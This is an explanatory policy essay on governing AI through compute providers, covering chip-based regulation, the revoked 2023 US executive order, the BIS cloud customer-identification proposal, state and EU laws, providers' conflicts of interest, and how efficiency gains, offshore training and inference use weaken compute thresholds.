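In 2023, Egan and Heim left open how a provider could tell training from other work without reading the customer's files. The network and power experiments described earlier have since answered part of that question, though mostly in small tests.

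### What makes computing power easier to regulate?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, explains why regulators might focus on chips even though data and algorithms also matter. Computing power in large amounts can be detected and measured, users can be denied access to it, and only a few companies make the best chips.

A cluster is detectable because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. This argument has become stronger as clusters have grown. OpenAI used about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). However, a regulator needs the operator's records to find out whose models are running in a data center, because a satellite picture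 does not show this.

Chips are excludable, meaning that their operator can keep others from using them. By contrast, the US government tried to keep others from using the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. But the operator's power to exclude helps a regulator only if the operator cooperates.

Computing power is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. The danger posed by a given number of operations is harder to judge. Sastry and colleagues accept that training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and that governments would have to keep revising any threshold based on it.

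### The executive order and the cloud proposal

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because such models might help somebody design a weapon even if they were trained with far less computation. Companies also had to report any cluster in a single data center with fast internal links that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s.

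The order also required the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers, which its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024. American providers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to drop a non-compliant reseller within 30 days, as the software trade association SIIA (2024) noted in its comments.

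The proposal was partly aimed at ordinary hackers, who rent American servers, use them briefly and move on before investigators can identify them. In an earlier consultation, companies told the government that providers normally asked new customers only for an email address and a payment method.

The AI part would have required providers to report any transaction they knew of with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" would have had the same broad meaning as in the export rules, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The Commerce Secretary would have set the technical definition of such a model and updated it over time.

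BIS received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Several trade associations objected in a joint letter, published by CCIA (2024), that cloud providers lack ready access to information about customers' training or security practices. This is a good objection to requiring detailed reports on how a customer trains its model, but a weaker one to requiring a large customer's name and chip-hours, which the provider needs for billing.

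SIIA argued that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which generally stops cloud providers from giving customers' records to the government without consent or a legal order. If SIIA is right, Congress could create an exception, but an executive order could not, because it cannot override a statute.

Some of the industry supported a narrower scheme. BSA, another software association, said know-your-customer requirements could be useful if they focused on the most capable models, and it asked for separate rules on AI and hacking. Microsoft had publicly called for such checks in 2023. In its comments on the proposal, it asked BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

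President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The requirement to identify foreign customers has a separate basis in Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021. A March 2026 Federal Register notice extended for another year the national emergency on which that order depends. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. BIS could still finalize the identity-check requirement under the 2021 order, but requiring reports on AI training would need a new legal basis.

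The closest rule now in force is the November 2026 export rule, which requires chip sellers to ask about a foreign data center's customer checks. Its threshold of 758 H100s is much lower than one of 10^26 operations, which that many chips would need more than ten years to perform at 40% of their peak speed. The rule is designed to find customers linked to restricted countries, and an American or British developer could train an untested model of any size without triggering it.

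### Do AI safety laws put duties on compute providers?

The EU AI Act places its duties for powerful models on the "provider", meaning the company that puts a model on the market rather than the company that rents it chips. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents chips needs its cloud company's help with that protection, so some of the work will reach compute providers through contracts.

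California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is also aimed at developers. Neither law requires cloud companies to check their customers or cut off their access.

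In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the operator of a very large computing cluster to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, ask whether the customer planned to do so, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, by contrast, requires state restrictions on the lawful use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

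Regulating developers directly makes sense when the government already knows who they are, as it does with OpenAI. Cloud providers' records would be useful for checking a known developer's claims and for finding unknown developers. The EU AI Act, for instance, relies on developers to notify the Commission themselves. A provider's billing records could reveal a company that had rented enough chips to pass 10^25 operations without notifying the Commission.

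### Which developers depend on someone else's chips?

The five American developers that Epoch AI covers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, based on the sum of its middle estimates. The estimates, released in September 2026, are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, because their parent companies also use their chips for other purposes.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Where the chips come from | Who could cut it off? |
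|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents nearly all of them | Outside providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents nearly all of them | Outside providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent, Meta, which also rents some | Meta, and outside providers for the rented part |
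| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 48% of the total. In 2026, both still mainly rented computing power from providers such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). They may come to depend less on these providers, since Anthropic has begun buying Google's TPUs and OpenAI is also interested in owning chips.

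Companies other than the five developers probably use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The five developers would then use about 30%. A newcomer could rent part of the rest, and a government could learn something new from checks on such customers.

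A provider can also be a poor judge of a developer if it has other financial interests in the company. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from these sales as its own and did not pay for the computing, according to Epoch AI. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI over a safety violation, it could lose rent, income from those sales and part of the value of its stake.

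Even a provider with no stake in a customer could lose a lot of revenue by suspending it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If all its providers suspended service for a month, they would put about $4.2 billion of revenue at risk.

A provider may also be too eager to cut off a customer. SpaceX now rents data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. If SpaceX could decide for itself what was unsafe and suspend Anthropic on that basis, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect its motives. Google both competes with Anthropic and invests in it, so its incentives conflict.

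Sastry and colleagues would therefore have a regulator make the decision and the cloud company carry it out, as hosting companies do when the law requires them to shut down an illegal drug market. This works for OpenAI and Anthropic, but for Google DeepMind it means ordering Google to stop its own project, which a regulator could do without a rule for compute providers.

Egan and Heim suggest extending their scheme to large technology companies that use their own chips, but they think this would probably need new legal authority. These companies would keep records on themselves, so an outside auditor would also need access to the meters or the machines.

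### If capable models need less computation

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. For example, DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, matched or beat later versions of GPT-4 on many tasks in DeepSeek's own tests. The model size and amount of data that DeepSeek reported imply that training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. A scheme that applied only to models trained with at least as much computation as GPT-4 would not have covered V3.

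Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from the companies with the most computing power, as long as more computation keeps improving results. A rule for the largest training runs would then cover new and dangerous abilities when they first appeared. Governments would have some time to prepare before smaller developers caught up.

That time could be short. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today and that the requirement halves every year. A customer with 10,000 H100s would need ten months to train the model now, but only 19 days four years from now. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to check many more customers, most of them harmless.

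A fixed threshold also covers more developers as they acquire more chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, all the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2023 would have needed about a month to perform 10^26 operations. Two years later, its much larger fleet could have done it in less than two days. Egan and Heim anticipated some of this, and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly and raise or lower it as the risks changed.

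Some AI risks involve too little computing power for any practical threshold to catch. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A compute provider could not pick out such a job from those of thousands of ordinary customers. Other safeguards would have to address these risks, such as checks by the companies that make DNA to order.

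Developers may also split training across more than one site. The 2023 order counted only clusters in a single data center, although Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several. A better rule would count linked sites together, as BIS did in November 2026. Training over ordinary internet connections is still a smaller concern. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents, but this took only about 1/1,700 of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

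### If developers move abroad

American companies are well placed to apply a common rule, since five of them own most of the world's AI computing power. But Egan and Heim warn that if the United States alone adopted such a rule, it could push privacy-minded customers to other countries' providers, which would weaken both the rule and the American cloud industry.

They propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force publishes standards and names the countries that fail to meet them, and banks in its member countries then examine customers from those countries more closely. An equivalent body for computing could tell chip makers and cloud providers which countries had weak checks. The United States could also make customer checks a condition of chip exports, as it did for export-control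 purposes in November 2026.

This pressure works on countries that need American chips and want good relations with Washington. It has little effect on a Chinese developer that uses Chinese chips in a data center in China, where the United States could not apply a safety rule without China's agreement. American developers would find it harder to escape a rule by moving their training abroad, because US law could still bind the companies themselves.

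In their letter, the trade associations asked BIS to require reports on large models only when countries of concern are involved, to avoid damaging relations with allies. That limit suits export control, which is concerned with hostile governments. It makes less sense for AI safety, because a model built in Britain or Japan could also be dangerous if its developer did not test it properly.

### If most chips run finished models

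Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training and left the running of models for later work. But OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of the company's computing power. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computation while it runs, which a training threshold does not count.

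The best reply is to regulate the amount of computing power a customer controls, whatever it uses the chips for. A threshold of 10,000 H100 equivalents, for example, would cover a company whether it used them to train a model or to run a million conversations. A cloud provider could apply this rule from its billing records, without having to identify which customers are training models. Before a large deployment, the developer might also have to submit the results of an independent safety audit, as Sastry and colleagues suggest.

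It would also cover some companies that pose little risk, such as a video service that uses its chips for recommendations. BIS exempted certain recommendation systems from its November rule for this reason, and a safety rule could do the same. The provider would again have to find out what its customers were using the chips for.

A capacity rule works best against harms that need many copies of a model, such as a very large automated hacking campaign. One copy of a leading model may run on a few dozen chips, and a criminal with stolen weights could rent that many from almost any provider. At the April 2026 rate that BCG gives, 24 H100s would cost about $1,500 a day, and neither the size nor the cost of such an order would make the customer stand out.
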